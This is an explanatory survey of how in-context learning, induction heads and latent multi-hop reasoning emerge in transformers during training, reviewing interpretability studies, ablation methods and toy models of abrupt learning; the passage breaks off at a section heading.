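# Sharp and gradual emergence of in-context learning and multi-step reasoning in transformers

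## In-context learning, induction heads and multi-step reasoning: the basic ideas

A transformer is the type of neural network behind almost all current large language models. Developers train it only to predict the next piece of a text from the pieces before it, but this training also produces abilities that nobody designed in. One is in-context learning, where the model uses examples in its input without any change to the network. For instance, after seeing three English words with their French translations, it will often translate a fourth. Another is multi-step reasoning, where the model combines facts, for instance to name the spouse of the person who performed a certain song.

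An untrained transformer can't learn in context or reason in multiple steps. Researchers disagree about whether each ability appears suddenly or gradually during training, and about which parts of the network produce it. Much of the disagreement starts from *In-context Learning and Induction Heads* (2022), in which Olsson, Elhage and colleagues proposed that a small circuit built around an "induction head", which forms abruptly early in training, accounts for most in-context learning.

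### Tokens, loss and the parts of a transformer

A language model reads text as tokens, which are words, fragments of words or punctuation marks from a fixed vocabulary. At each position it gives every token in the vocabulary a probability of coming next. The loss at a position is the negative natural logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the token that did come next:

$$L_t = -\ln p(x_t \mid x_1, \dots, x_{t-1})$$

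The unit of loss is the nat. The loss is 0.69 nats when the model gives the right token a probability of one half, 2.30 nats when the probability is one tenth, and zero when it is one. A drop of 0.4 nats means that the probability on the right token is about one and a half times what it was. Training adjusts the model's weights (also called parameters), the numbers that determine its computation, to reduce the average loss. Researchers save copies of the weights, called checkpoints, during training and can later run any test on each copy.

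Each token becomes a vector, a list of hundreds or thousands of numbers, which passes through a stack of layers. Each layer reads the vector and adds the result of its computation to it. In *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021) call this running sum the residual stream and treat it as a communication channel between layers. Whatever an early layer adds at a position stays there for later layers to read, unless one of them erases it. After the last layer, the model converts the vector into a score, called a logit, for each token in the vocabulary, and then converts the logits into probabilities.

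A standard layer has an attention part and an MLP part (a multilayer perceptron, a small network that works on each position separately). Only attention moves information between positions. It consists of several heads running in parallel. A head computes a query vector $q_i$ at the current position, and a key $k_j$ and a value $v_j$ at every position up to and including it. The attention weight from position $i$ to position $j$ is

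$$A_{i,j} = \frac{\exp(q_i \cdot k_j)}{\sum_{m \le i} \exp(q_i \cdot k_m)}$$

and the head adds to position $i$ a transformed version of the weighted average $\sum_j A_{i,j} v_j$. Queries and keys therefore settle where a head reads, and values settle what it carries over. The two can be studied apart, which is most of what makes the induction circuit intelligible.

### Two measures of in-context learning

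Few-shot accuracy is the measure of in-context learning closest to everyday use. It is how often a model produces the right output for a new input after seeing a few worked examples of the task in its prompt. *Which Attention Heads Matter for In-Context Learning?* (Yin and Steinhardt, 2025) measures it with ten examples per prompt, over 19 tasks with 100 prompts each.

The other measure ignores tasks altogether. Text gets easier to predict the more of it has gone before, and one can simply ask how much easier. The token-loss difference is

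$$\Delta = L_{50} - L_{500}$$

averaged over many texts, so a larger value means that the model gains more from the extra 450 tokens. Olsson and colleagues subtract the other way round, which makes their scores negative; $L_{50} - L_{500}$ is the later convention. They admit that the two positions are somewhat arbitrary. By token 50 a text has usually given away its language and what sort of document it is, and token 500 sits near the end of the 512-token passages they measured.

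These two measures are very different. The token-loss difference includes everything context can help with, from repeated names to topic and style, so it cannot isolate any one skill. It also doesn't reflect how good the model is overall, since losses of 4.0 and 3.6 give the same score as losses of 2.4 and 2.0. In small models, Olsson and colleagues even found that disabling most heads other than induction heads raised measured in-context learning, apparently because the damaged model was worse at ordinary prediction, which left more room for context to help. Few-shot accuracy has none of these problems, but it depends on the choice of tasks. In 2022 it was reasonable to expect the two measures to move together on average. Yin and Steinhardt later found heads whose removal hurts one far more than the other, so a claim about "in-context learning" is hard to interpret without knowing which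 measure it uses.

Few-shot tasks differ in whether the prompt contains the answer. *In-Context Learning Beyond Copying* (Şahin, Feucht and colleagues, 2025) gives "foil car purple: foil, pen cloud window:" as an example of an extractive task, where the model only has to find the answer, "pen", in the prompt and copy it. "Greece: Athens, China: Beijing, Egypt" is abstractive, because "Cairo" doesn't appear in the prompt and has to come from the model's weights. Some abstractive tasks have only a handful of possible answers, so the right one often appears among the worked examples by chance, and a model can score by copying it. Şahin and colleagues therefore also run a version in which no example has the same answer as the test item.

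### The induction circuit, step by step

The opening paragraph of *Harry Potter* repeats the phrase "The Dursleys", which is four tokens in the models of Olsson and colleagues. A shorter text, "The Dursleys had a secret. The Dursleys", might split into tokens as shown below. The model has reached position 11, the second "urs", and must predict the next token.

| Position | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 10 | 11 |
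|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Token | The | D | urs | leys | had | a | secret | . | The | D | urs |
| Added by the previous-token head | – | The | D | urs | leys | had | a | secret | . | The | D |

First, a previous-token head in an earlier layer attends from each position to the one before it. It writes that token's identity into the residual stream at the current position. Position 4 then holds information about both its own token, "leys", and the token before it, "urs".

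In a later layer, the induction head forms its query at position 11 from the current token, "urs". It forms its keys from what the previous-token head wrote at each position. The query therefore matches position 4, where that head wrote "urs", and not position 3, where the token "urs" appears. Elhage and colleagues describe this one-position shift of the keys as the central trick.

Finally, the head copies the value at position 4, which encodes "leys", and its output raises the logit of "leys" as the next token.

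The rule is that if A was followed by B earlier in the text, B becomes more likely after A now. It works even for random tokens or a surname that never occurred in the training data. When the current token has not appeared earlier, the induction heads that Elhage and colleagues examined attend to the first token and contribute almost nothing. The rule can also mislead. After two mentions of "Mrs Dursley", it makes "Dursley" more likely after "Mrs", even when the text is about to mention "Mrs Potter" for the first time.

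To find such heads in a large network, researchers usually test behaviour and do not take the weights apart. They feed the model $s$ random tokens and then the same tokens again, $r_1 r_2 \dots r_s r_1 r_2 \dots r_{s-1}$. For head $h$ in layer $l$, the prefix-matching score in the form that Şahin and colleagues use is

$$\text{PrefixMatching}(l,h) = \frac{1}{s-1}\sum_{i=1}^{s-1} A^{(l,h)}_{s+i,\,i+1}$$

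Position $s+i$ holds the second copy of $r_i$, and position $i+1$ holds the token that followed the first copy, so the score is the average share of attention that goes to the position induction requires. A perfect induction head scores 1, and a head that spread its attention evenly would score about 0.03 when $s = 25$. The test uses random tokens because in ordinary prose a head could attend to the right word just by favouring words that plausibly come next.

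The prefix-matching score measures only where a head attends. Olsson and colleagues also require copying, meaning that the head raises the logit of the token it attends to. A head can do well on the first measure and poorly on the second, as did one in their 13-billion-parameter model that helped with translation, which scored 0.85 on prefix matching and 0.20 on copying. A high score also doesn't identify the mechanism behind the attention pattern. In GPT-2, Olsson and colleagues saw signs of another mechanism for the same behaviour, in which an early head finds the previous occurrence of the current token and passes on its *position*, and a later head attends one place further along.

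### Why one ordinary attention layer cannot do this

Without the previous-token head, position 4 holds only "leys". The attention weight from position 11 to position 4 then depends only on the tokens at those positions, "urs" and "leys", and on the positions themselves. It does not depend on "urs" also being at position 3, which is the one fact the induction head needs.

A single layer can still learn a cruder form of copying. If "leys" often follows "urs" in the training data, a head can learn to attend from "urs" to any earlier "leys" and copy it. Elhage and colleagues show that one-layer models without MLPs consist of pairwise word statistics plus rules of this kind, which they call skip-trigrams, where an earlier token A and the current token B change the odds that C comes next. These rules are rigid, so a head that promotes both "keep … in mind" and "keep … at bay" must also promote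 "keep … in bay". They also don't help with a name that never appeared in the training data.

Sanford, Hsu and Telgarsky (2024), in *One-layer transformers fail to solve the induction heads task*, prove a limit of this sort. Their task is to output, at each position, the token that followed the most recent earlier occurrence of the current token. For a single layer with $h$ heads, vectors of $m$ numbers and $p$ bits of precision to solve it on inputs of length $n$, the product must satisfy

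$$h\,m\,p = \Omega(n)$$

that is, it must grow at least in proportion to the input. Two layers manage with a fixed number of heads, a fixed width and precision that grows only as $\log n$.

The proof uses the layer to send a message from Alice to Bob. Alice holds $k$ secret bits and Bob wants one of them, but only Bob knows which. They write out a sequence in which each of Alice's bits follows a marker, and Bob sets the marker before his chosen bit to "?" and all the other markers to 0. The sequence ends in another "?", so the correct induction output there is Bob's chosen bit. Since attention is a weighted average, Alice can summarise her share of it with one average and one normalising constant per head, which takes on the order of $hmp$ bits. No scheme can deliver an arbitrary one of $k$ bits with a message shorter than $k$ bits, so $hmp$ cannot be much smaller than $k$, which is about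 half of $n$. *The Transformer Cookbook* (2025), a collection of hand-built transformer constructions, repeats this limit and adds that it also applies to recognising properly matched brackets.

The theorem does not rule out one-layer induction at every size. A wide enough layer could gather a record of the entire context at the last position, and later processing could do the lookup. The small models of Olsson and colleagues had 12 heads per layer, vectors of 768 numbers and a window of 8,192 tokens, and 12 × 768 exceeds 8,192 even before counting bits of precision. For networks of that size, the missing label at position 4 explains the failure of one-layer induction better than the bound does. It also suggests a fix, which Olsson and colleagues built. They blended the previous token's key into each key, which gives a single layer the information it needs for induction.

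### Latent reasoning and chain of thought

Answering "Who is the spouse of the performer of Imagine?" takes two facts, one for each hop. The first hop leads from the song to its performer, John Lennon, and the second from Lennon to his spouse, Yoko Ono. Lennon's name is not in the question. Yang, Gribovskaya and colleagues (2024), in *Do Large Language Models Latently Perform Multi-Hop Reasoning?*, call such a middle item the bridge entity.

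*Lessons from Studying Two-Hop Latent Reasoning* (Balesni, Korbak and Evans, 2024) uses this question to show two ways of answering. With chain of thought, the model can first write that the performer is John Lennon and then name his spouse. In latent multi-hop reasoning, the model must answer "Yoko Ono" immediately, and if it represents Lennon at all, it does so only as a pattern in the residual stream.

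Once the model has written "John Lennon", the name is a token like any other, and the model can start looking up his spouse from the bottom layer. In the latent case, the model has to do both lookups in a single forward pass, and the layers that hold the fact about the song have to come before those that hold the fact about the marriage. *Physics of Language Models* (2026) points out that depth within a pass and the number of written steps are separate resources, so a chain of thought of the same length can in principle cover twice as many hops if each written step covers two instead of one.

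A correct immediate answer doesn't prove that the model combined two facts. The training data may have contained the two-hop answer outright, or the model may have linked "Imagine" directly to Yoko Ono because pages about the song tend to mention her. Balesni and colleagues also warn of the opposite error, since an artificial test can make a model fail at something it can do in more natural conditions.

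Where the facts come from also matters. In the Lennon question, both facts are stored in the weights. Other tests put the facts in the prompt, so latent reasoning overlaps with in-context learning: the model has to look something up in the text and use the result for another lookup. *Physics of Language Models* does this with a prompt containing three birth years, three statements that two people were born in the same year, and a question. Models with 8 billion parameters, trained on a trillion tokens, did not reliably beat the one-in-three accuracy of guessing. Much stronger models do far better on a different test. In *Recent LLMs can do 2-hop and 3-hop latent (no-CoT) reasoning*, Greenblatt asked questions such as which element has an atomic number equal to the age at which Tesla died. Without writing out steps, GPT-4 got 9.7% of the two-hop questions right and Gemini 3 Pro got 60%, helped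 by a meaningless count from 1 to 300 placed after the question.

### What "sharp" and "gradual" can refer to

The same model's learning can correctly be described as both sharp and gradual, partly because the descriptions may rely on graphs with different horizontal axes. A curve over training time follows one model across checkpoints, while a curve over model size compares finished models. An ability that appears suddenly between a small model and a large one may have grown quite steadily while the large one trained. The change from GPT-4 to Gemini 3 Pro fits neither type of curve, because the two models differ in far more than size.

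How sudden a rise looks also depends on the spacing of checkpoints, because a rise between two neighbouring checkpoints looks like a jump whether it took the whole interval or a small part of it. Olsson and colleagues saved their small models every 50 steps, 200 times in all, but their large ones only 14 or 15 times, mostly at intervals that doubled.

Whether learning looks sharp or gradual also depends on what one plots. Training loss is an average over an enormous number of tokens, and Olsson and colleagues note that a model could learn arithmetic without visibly changing it. Many abrupt gains at different moments can add up to a smooth curve. One large gain can also make the whole average jump. Şahin and colleagues found that the token-loss difference of a normally trained model rises sharply when computed over all tokens, but not when computed only over tokens that induction cannot predict.

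Finally, a change may occur in a model's behaviour, which accuracy measures, or in its internal structure, which the prefix-matching score measures, and the two need not change together. The internal steps behind a two-hop answer can also improve separately. In LLaMA-2 models from 7 to 70 billion parameters, Yang and colleagues found that signs of the first hop became clearly more frequent with size, while signs of the second stayed roughly level.

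"Phase change" is the usual name for a large change in behaviour within a short stretch of training. Olsson and colleagues compare it to melting ice, but the term does not imply a phase transition in the physicist's sense.

### Ablation and activation patching

When a circuit and an ability emerge at the same time, the circuit may not be producing the ability. Researchers test whether it is by intervening in the network.

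Ablation means disabling a component and measuring how much worse the model performs. The simplest version replaces a head's output with zero. However, later layers may never have received that value in training, so performance can drop because the input is unusual rather than because information is missing. Yin and Steinhardt therefore substitute the head's average output. Olsson and colleagues mostly run the model once to record where every head attends, then run it again with one head's output set to zero and all the attention patterns held fixed. Fixing the patterns hides most of a previous-token head's contribution, because that head works by changing where the induction head attends.

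Activation patching copies an internal value from one run of a model into another. It tests whether that value is enough to restore a behaviour, whereas ablation tests whether the model needs a component. Yin and Steinhardt average a head's output over prompts with correct examples, such as countries paired with their capitals. They then insert this average into runs on prompts where the answers are shuffled among the examples, and measure how much the probability of the right answer recovers. Heads that produce a large recovery are called function vector heads, because their output encodes which task the examples demonstrate.

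The two methods can also be combined. *What needs to go right for an induction head?* (2024) does this with a small two-layer model that had learned an in-context task almost perfectly. The experimenters fixed the second layer's attention patterns and values at those from a normal run, then removed the first layer's heads. Accuracy fell by 0.01 percentage points, to 99.98%. Any effect the first-layer heads had on the answer therefore came almost entirely through the second layer.

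Neither method gives a clean list of the components involved. For example, a later layer may use two heads but work nearly as well with either one alone. Removing the heads one at a time would then make both look unnecessary.

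## What training runs show: the early jump in in-context learning

The 2022 proposal about induction heads began with an observation about timing. Olsson and colleagues followed 34 transformers through training, with one run per model. Most were small models trained for the study, with one to six layers and with or without MLPs. The rest were full-scale models from their employer, the AI company Anthropic, ranging from 13 million parameters in 4 layers to 13 billion in 40. In the models with more than one layer, the token-loss difference was below 0.15 nats early in training, rose to about 0.4 nats within a short stretch, and then stayed there.

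Olsson and colleagues put the rise in in-context learning between roughly 2.5 and 5 billion training tokens, which for the large models is 1–2% of the way through training. In their technical notes, they put it at 1 to 3 billion tokens for the small models. After the rise, a model's predictions kept improving past about the 50th token of a text, where they had largely stopped improving before. A two-layer model ended up with about the same in-context learning score as the 13-billion-parameter one. The researchers had expected in-context learning to grow gradually with training and to be greater in larger models.

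### Other changes in the same window

Olsson and colleagues also measured every attention head's prefix-matching score at every checkpoint. In the same window, the scores of some heads rose abruptly from near zero. But the one-layer models never formed induction heads, and their token-loss difference never rose much.

The change is also visible in the training loss, which normally falls steeply at first and then flattens. In this window the loss briefly falls faster again, leaving a small bump in the curve. Olsson and colleagues found no other place in training where the curve bends this way. In the small models, the curve also first separates from that of a one-layer model in this window. Because the loss is an average over so much text, a visible bump means that predictions changed across a large share of ordinary text.

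To see whether the models' predictions changed in kind, the researchers recorded each checkpoint's loss on the same 10,000 tokens, each from a different text, which gave a list of 10,000 numbers per checkpoint. Principal component analysis finds the directions in which these lists vary most. When the checkpoints are plotted along the top two directions, each training run forms a path. The paths of the deeper models turn abruptly during the early jump in in-context learning, while the path of the one-layer model does not. The turn means that the deeper models began to improve on a different mix of tokens, but the plot does not show which tokens, and it omits variation outside the top two directions.

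Olsson and colleagues looked at single tokens in the opening paragraph of *Harry Potter*. During the early jump in in-context learning, the models became much better at predicting "leys" in later mentions of "The Dursleys". They became worse at the first "Mrs Potter", where they now favoured "Dursley". This mistake is better evidence of the induction rule than the improvement is, because many mechanisms could help with a repeated name, but a model that gets worse just where repetition misleads is probably applying that rule. The example covers only one paragraph of one book, and Olsson and colleagues offer it only as an illustration.

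### How much the shared timing proves

Olsson and colleagues graded their own evidence. The table gives the grade of their strongest argument for each claim.

| Claim | Small models without MLPs | Small models with MLPs | Large models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Induction heads produce some in-context learning | Strong, causal | Strong, causal | Medium, correlational and mechanistic |
| Induction heads produce most in-context learning | Strong, causal | Medium, causal | Medium, correlational |

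The strong evidence grades come mainly from ablations, which the researchers did not run on the large models. The shared timing alone is graded "medium, correlational" for both claims at every model size. More than three quarters of the final token-loss difference appears in the window, but the researchers caution that it would be naive to treat this as the share of in-context learning that induction heads produce.

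Something else could cause both the formation of induction heads and the jump in in-context learning. If models first learn to combine layers at this point, many other mechanisms that depend on combining heads could form at the same time as induction heads. Larger models have more heads available for such mechanisms, so above some size these mechanisms could contribute more to the jump than induction heads do. Olsson and colleagues consider this the most compelling alternative to their account.

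The 34 runs are also not fully independent. All the models except those used to test a different dataset were trained on the same tokens in the same order, so a peculiarity of the data at that point could in principle have affected them all at once. A particular passage is an unlikely cause, because the models trained only on books went through the same change. The training schedule is harder to rule out. Olsson and colleagues report that the window of 1 to 3 billion tokens does not match any scheduled change, but in the small models the learning rate, which sets how far each update moves the weights, was still rising until 1.5 billion tokens, which is inside that window.

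The timing is also imprecise for the large models because, as Olsson and colleagues acknowledge, they have few checkpoints. The ones near the jump were saved after 2,048 and 4,096 updates, or 2.1 and 4.3 billion tokens for most of these models, and the next came at 8.6 billion. Only one falls between 2.5 and 5 billion tokens. Two quantities that rise between the same two checkpoints could have risen at quite different times.

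The mechanism may still change during the plateau after the jump. Predictions at token 50 keep improving during training, so a constant gap means predictions at token 500 improve by the same amount. New mechanisms may account for some of that improvement. Olsson and colleagues therefore consider the case for induction heads stronger at the time of the jump than at the end of training.

The equal scores of small and large models are similarly limited as evidence, because they measure only the improvement between tokens 50 and 500. Large models predict better at every position, but most of their advantage appears within the first ten tokens. Olsson and colleagues tried other pairs of positions and again found little variation between models. They suggest that a large model's 0.4 nats may be harder to gain, because its predictions are already better at token 50, but they don't know why the gains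 should still be so nearly equal.

### Heads that translate and match patterns

Literal copying can't explain most in-context learning, because most uses of a prompt don't involve exact repetition. The proposal therefore assumes that induction heads in large models also work on approximate matches. If the current token resembles an earlier one, the head would find what followed the earlier token and make something similar more likely to come next. Olsson and colleagues looked for such heads in their 13-billion-parameter model and described three that pass their tests on random tokens.

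One head mainly copies names, phrases and whole sentences from earlier in the text. Another helps with translation. In a prompt with the same sentence in English, French and German, it attends from each word to the earlier word whose translation should come next, even where the word order differs. It does not always raise the logit of the right translation directly, so later layers probably complete the translation.

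The last head matches patterns. Its test consists of lines such as "June lion: 0" and "blue pear: 3", where the number depends on the types of the two words:

| | Animal | Fruit |
|---|---|---|
| Month | 0 | 1 |
| Colour | 2 | 3 |

To predict the number after a new pair, the model can look for an earlier line with the same two types. This head put about 65% of its attention on the correct positions, compared with about 25% if it had spread its attention evenly over the earlier numbers. It often skipped lines that shared a word with the new pair but belonged to another type.

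Olsson and colleagues rate these examples as showing only "plausibility". They chose three heads out of 1,600 and tested a handful of tasks, so the examples can't show how much of the model's in-context learning works this way. They also didn't disable the heads to see whether translation got worse.

Earlier layers may also handle the harder part of the task. If they already represent "temple" and "Tempel" in nearly the same way, a head that only matches and copies will appear to translate. Olsson and colleagues mention this possibility. The induction head would then be a necessary step in a longer process, and the earlier layers would account for much of the result. Some heads that score well on prefix matching do not make the token they find more likely, and in the models with more than 16 layers, a few make it *less* likely.

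### Predicting when induction heads form

If the training set-up determines when induction heads form, models with the same set-up should form them at about the same time. Aoyama, Wilcox and Schneider (2025) tested this in *Predicting the Emergence of Induction Heads in Language Model Pretraining* by varying two settings. The batch size $B$ is the number of passages a model processes before each weight update, and the context size $C$ is the number of tokens in each passage. They trained models of 50, 125 and 350 million parameters on a billion tokens of English web text and saved 30 checkpoints of each. They also included six models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters from Pythia, a public family with many saved checkpoints.

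For each run they plotted the highest prefix-matching score of any head and fitted three straight segments to the curve. The first bend, where the score begins its steep rise, is their formation point. Across 35 runs, the number of updates before this point fits

$$U = \frac{e^{13.26}}{B^{0.37}\,C^{0.62}}$$

Each update uses $B \times C$ tokens, so the number of training tokens is

$$N = UBC = e^{13.26}\,B^{0.63}\,C^{0.38}$$

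The Pythia models use batches of 1,024 passages with 2,048 tokens each. Since $e^{13.26}$ is about 574,000, $1024^{0.37}$ is about 13 and $2048^{0.62}$ is about 113, the equation gives

$$U \approx \frac{574{,}000}{13 \times 113} \approx 390$$

At 2.1 million tokens per update, that is about 0.82 billion tokens.

According to the equation, doubling the batch size reduces the number of updates needed for induction heads to appear by about 23% but increases the number of tokens needed by about 55%. Larger batches therefore make induction heads appear earlier on a graph of updates and later on a graph of tokens.

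Aoyama and colleagues estimated that model size has almost no effect on the timing, with a margin of error that allows a shift of only about a third for every tenfold increase in parameters. This explains why Olsson and colleagues saw the same window across sizes. It also weakens Olsson and colleagues' argument that the two changes coincide in too many models to be an accident. If one set-up fixes the timing for every size, a coincidence in one model will recur in the others. Aoyama and colleagues didn't measure the token-loss difference, so their runs can't show whether it moves together with the heads when the set-up changes.

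The equation fits well within the range it covers. When Aoyama and colleagues held back a fifth of the runs and predicted them from the rest, the equation explained 77–93% of the variation. Repeating six set-ups with different random seeds moved the formation point only slightly. But refitting the equation to just those six set-ups changed the exponent for batch size from 0.37 to 0.47, so the exponent is not reliable to two decimal places.

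The Pythia prediction is not an independent test either, since the Pythia models were among the 35 runs. The small models of Olsson and colleagues provide one because they were not used to fit the equation. They were trained on about a million tokens per update in passages of 8,192 tokens, or about 128 passages per batch. For these values the equation predicts a change at 0.37 billion tokens, but it was observed at 1 to 3 billion. The slow rise of the learning rate may have delayed it. Aoyama and colleagues also suspect that very long passages can delay the formation of induction heads, because a head must find the right token among more distractors. The equation is better at explaining why models of different sizes change at about the same point in training than at predicting when the change will happen in an unfamiliar set-up.

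Whether induction heads form depends on how often the training data repeats itself. On natural text, Aoyama and colleagues found none in models with a context of 16 tokens or fewer, and over 95% of passages that short contain no repeated pair of tokens. A short context does not by itself prevent induction, since Tom Lieberum, who commented on the original study, found that models easily learned it from artificial data with a context of only four tokens.

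Aoyama and colleagues then generated text in which they controlled how often a token recurs within a passage and how often the recurring token has the same successor as before. The second factor mattered more. When only 10% of recurring tokens had the same successor, no induction heads formed, however common recurrence was. When 10% of all tokens were recurrences, heads formed as long as the successor was the same at least 30% of the time. In a separate experiment on natural text, more repetition made the heads stronger but did not significantly change when they began to form.

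Forming induction heads earlier does not always lead to a lower final loss. With 1,024-token passages, a batch size of 64 gave the lowest final loss on new text, although larger batches produced the heads in fewer updates.

### After the jump

These results concern the start of the process, but in *When Do Attention Circuits Form?*, Xu (2026) followed attention heads to the end of training in three public models. Pythia 1B and OLMo 1B are ordinary transformers with about a billion parameters each. OLMoE has 7 billion parameters but uses only about 1 billion for each token, because it sends the token through 8 of 64 small "expert" networks.

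Xu gave each model 2,000 random sequences that contain a pair AB and end with a second A. A head's selectivity is its attention from the last A to B, divided by a baseline for its attention to other positions. Xu counted a head as an induction head if its selectivity was at least 50.

The same test identified attention sinks, which are heads that direct much of their attention to the first token whatever the text contains. A head needed a ratio of at least 30 to count as one.

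| | Pythia 1B | OLMo 1B | OLMoE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training tokens in total | 300 billion | 3,048 billion | 5,117 billion |
| First tested checkpoint with three induction heads | 6 billion | 23 billion | 20 billion |
| Share of training at that checkpoint | 2% | 0.8% | 0.4% |
| First tested checkpoint where half of all heads are sinks | 300 billion | 264 billion | 419 billion |
| Overlap of early and final induction heads | 0.33 | 0.33 | 0.29 |

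Induction heads were therefore present within about the first 2% of training in Pythia, OLMo and OLMoE. Exactly when they appeared is much less certain. Xu reports ten checkpoints per model, but the paper lists nine for Pythia, nine for OLMo and eight for OLMoE. The point given for OLMoE is its earliest public checkpoint. Pythia's main series has no checkpoints between 1.1 and 6.3 billion tokens, but a separate measurement found a head with a selectivity of 125 at about 2.1 billion. This is compatible with the equation of Aoyama and colleagues, which predicts a rise beginning near 0.8 billion tokens.

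OLMo fits the equation less well. It also uses about two million tokens per update, so its induction heads should start to form at around a billion tokens. Aoyama and colleagues left the OLMo family out because they expected the heads to form before its first checkpoint. Xu found that the heads passed the threshold between roughly 10 and 23 billion tokens. Part of this gap arises because a head passes a strict threshold some time after its score begins to rise. Xu's dates for OLMo also conflict, since one analysis shows two of the three final heads in place at 10 billion tokens and another implies only one. Ai2's later *Model Card for OLMo 2 1B Early Training Checkpoints* describes a collection of frequent early checkpoints, which would allow a much finer study of a similar model.

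Heads may begin to change before they visibly perform induction. Xu measured how varied each head's output was across the test sequences, in effect counting the independent directions it used. For the strongest induction head in Pythia, this number rose from 2.6 to 27 between 0.13 and 0.54 billion tokens, while the head's selectivity was still below 1. The outputs of all ten final induction heads that Xu examined became more varied at or before the checkpoint where the heads passed the threshold. But the measure also rises in heads that end up doing something else, so it can't be used to predict which heads will perform induction.

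#### Attention sinks

Sinks spread through the network later than induction heads appear. OLMo took 11 times as many training tokens to turn half of its heads into sinks as it took to form three induction heads, and OLMoE took 21 times as many. The sinks spread outwards from the middle layers and never appeared in the first two layers.

These ratios exaggerate the separation because they compare the appearance of a few induction heads with the point at which half of all heads are sinks. If the threshold for sinks is 10% of heads instead, OLMoE reached it at 41 billion tokens, one checkpoint after the earliest available, and Pythia reached it at the first tested checkpoint that contained induction heads. The data do show that attention keeps changing on a large scale long after the first induction heads form.

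Xu describes the growth of sinks as gradual in Pythia and OLMoE but as a sharp phase transition in OLMo, where their share rose from 7.4% to 70.3%. Those two figures come from checkpoints at 117 and 264 billion tokens. Xu tested no checkpoints between them, so the rise could have been sudden or could have taken the whole 147 billion tokens. That interval is about half of Pythia's entire training and nearly 60 times as wide as the window in which Olsson and colleagues saw their jump.

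The contrast with OLMoE also depends on the scale of the horizontal axis. Between 20 and 104 billion tokens, OLMoE's share of sinks rose from 3.5% to 42.2%, slightly faster per token than OLMo's supposed jump. OLMo's rise looks sharper on a logarithmic axis because it came later and spanned a smaller proportional increase in training tokens.

Xu attributes the difference between OLMo and OLMoE to their architecture because, Xu says, both were trained on the same text collection, DCLM. However, the *Model Card for OLMo 1B July 2024* from Ai2, which developed OLMo, describes data based on a different collection, Dolma. Ai2's repository for the model, *OLMo-1B-0724-hf*, also lists Dolma. If OLMo was trained on Dolma, the two models differ in both data and architecture, and the comparison can't separate the effects. Each model is also a single training run, so chance could account for some of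 the difference.

#### Induction heads that come and go

The induction heads present early in training are mostly not the ones present at the end. Xu divided the number of heads present at both times by the number present at either time and got about a third in each model. Only a few heads were present at each time, so a single head can change this ratio a lot, but it stayed between 0.2 and 0.5 when Xu varied the threshold.

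Some of the changes were large. OLMoE's two strongest early induction heads had selectivities of 165 and 156, which fell to 3 and 1 by the end of training. Another OLMoE head's selectivity rose from 25 to 165. In OLMo, the original set gained heads and lost none.

Xu then disabled the heads that had lost their selectivity. In Pythia, disabling them lowered accuracy on the induction test by 10.2 percentage points when they were new, but made no meaningful difference at the end of training, by which time they had become attention sinks. In OLMoE, disabling the group of fading heads still lowered accuracy by 4 points at the end of training, although one head in the group had become a sink and no longer mattered.

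OLMoE's two strongest early heads had changed in another way, and now attended to the previous occurrence of the current token instead of the token after it. Finding that occurrence can be a step in induction, as in the alternative mechanism that Olsson and colleagues saw in GPT-2. One of the two heads no longer counted as an induction head at the end of training, but disabling it then still reduced performance by 3.1 points. Another OLMoE head had attended to previous occurrences throughout training and never met the definition of an induction head, yet disabling it reduced performance by 3.2 points, compared with about 0.5 for randomly chosen heads in the same layer.

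The models gave the right token in only about 4–5% of these final tests, so a loss of 3 percentage points removes most of the remaining accuracy. But small disturbances also matter more when accuracy is this low, so Xu repeated the random comparison four to eight times. The results suggest that counting induction heads can miss parts of the circuit, and that a model can keep the ability while the heads responsible for it change.

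## Why induction heads form abruptly: small models and theory

Checkpoints from large training runs show when in-context learning jumps, but it is hard to tell from them why the jump is so steep. Researchers have therefore studied networks small enough to inspect completely, and simplified versions that they can analyse with equations. Most of their explanations start from the fact that the induction circuit's parts are of little use alone. A previous-token head doesn't help with induction until a later head uses its output, and the later head has nothing to match until the previous-token head works.

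### Parts that are useful only together

A calculation with two numbers shows how this can cause a long wait and then a fast rise. It is an illustration and does not model a transformer. Let $a$ and $b$ be the strengths of two parts, and let the loss depend only on their product, which should be 1:

$$L = \tfrac{1}{2}(1 - ab)^2$$

Gradient flow is an idealised form of training with infinitely small updates. Under gradient flow, $a$ changes at the rate $b(1-ab)$ and $b$ at the rate $a(1-ab)$, so each part learns slowly while the other is weak. If they start equal they stay equal, and their product $s = ab$ obeys

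$$\frac{ds}{dt} = 2s(1-s)$$

From $s = 0.000001$, the product takes about 4.6 time units to reach 0.01, and the loss falls by only 2% during that time. The product reaches one half about 6.9 units after the start, and its rise from 10% to 90% takes only about 2.2 units. The curve has a plateau followed by a steep section, but it is continuous everywhere.

If $b$ is already 1, then $a$ changes at the rate $1-a$, which is fastest at the start, so there is no plateau. Adding a third factor lengthens the plateau. With three equal factors and the same starting product, the product takes about 99 time units to reach one half, but the rise from 10% to 90% still takes only about 2.

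*What needs to go right for an induction head?* applies this reasoning to a two-layer attention-only transformer. Each prompt contains two labelled images, then a third image of the same kind as one of the first two, and the network has to give the matching label. The labels change at random from prompt to prompt, so memorising them doesn't help. With five possible labels, a random guess is right 20% of the time. The network soon reached about 50% by splitting its predictions between the two labels in the prompt, then barely improved for a long time. Accuracy finally rose abruptly to 99.99%, at the same time as induction heads formed.

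To find the interacting parts, the experimenters used a method they call clamping. They took a network with only one active head in the second layer and, from the first training step, replaced some of its internal values with those a finished circuit would produce. They trained the rest of the network as usual.

| Already in place | Still to learn | Course of the loss |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | Whole circuit | Plateau, then a fall lasting about 200,000 steps |
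| Attention to the previous token | Everything else | Similar plateau and fall |
| Whole first-layer step | Matching and copying | Much sharper fall, lasting about 75,000 steps |
| Copying | First-layer step and matching | Short plateau, then a fall lasting about 50,000 steps |
| First-layer step and copying | Matching | Close to a smooth exponential |
| First-layer step and matching | Copying | Smooth exponential |

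Matching and copying are each learned smoothly when the rest of the circuit already works, as $a$ is when $b$ is 1. The experimenters concluded that the plateau comes from the interaction among the first-layer step, matching and copying. Earlier explanations focused on finding the right token and treated copying it as easy.

Matching and copying also respond to different properties of the data. More kinds of image slowed only matching, while more labels slowed only copying. Either change delayed the jump in the full network.

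The full network had eight heads in its second layer, and many of them became strong induction heads. With only one of these heads active throughout training, the network still learned the task, but more slowly. Extra heads therefore speed up learning even when the trained network could perform the task without them.

### A chain of three steps

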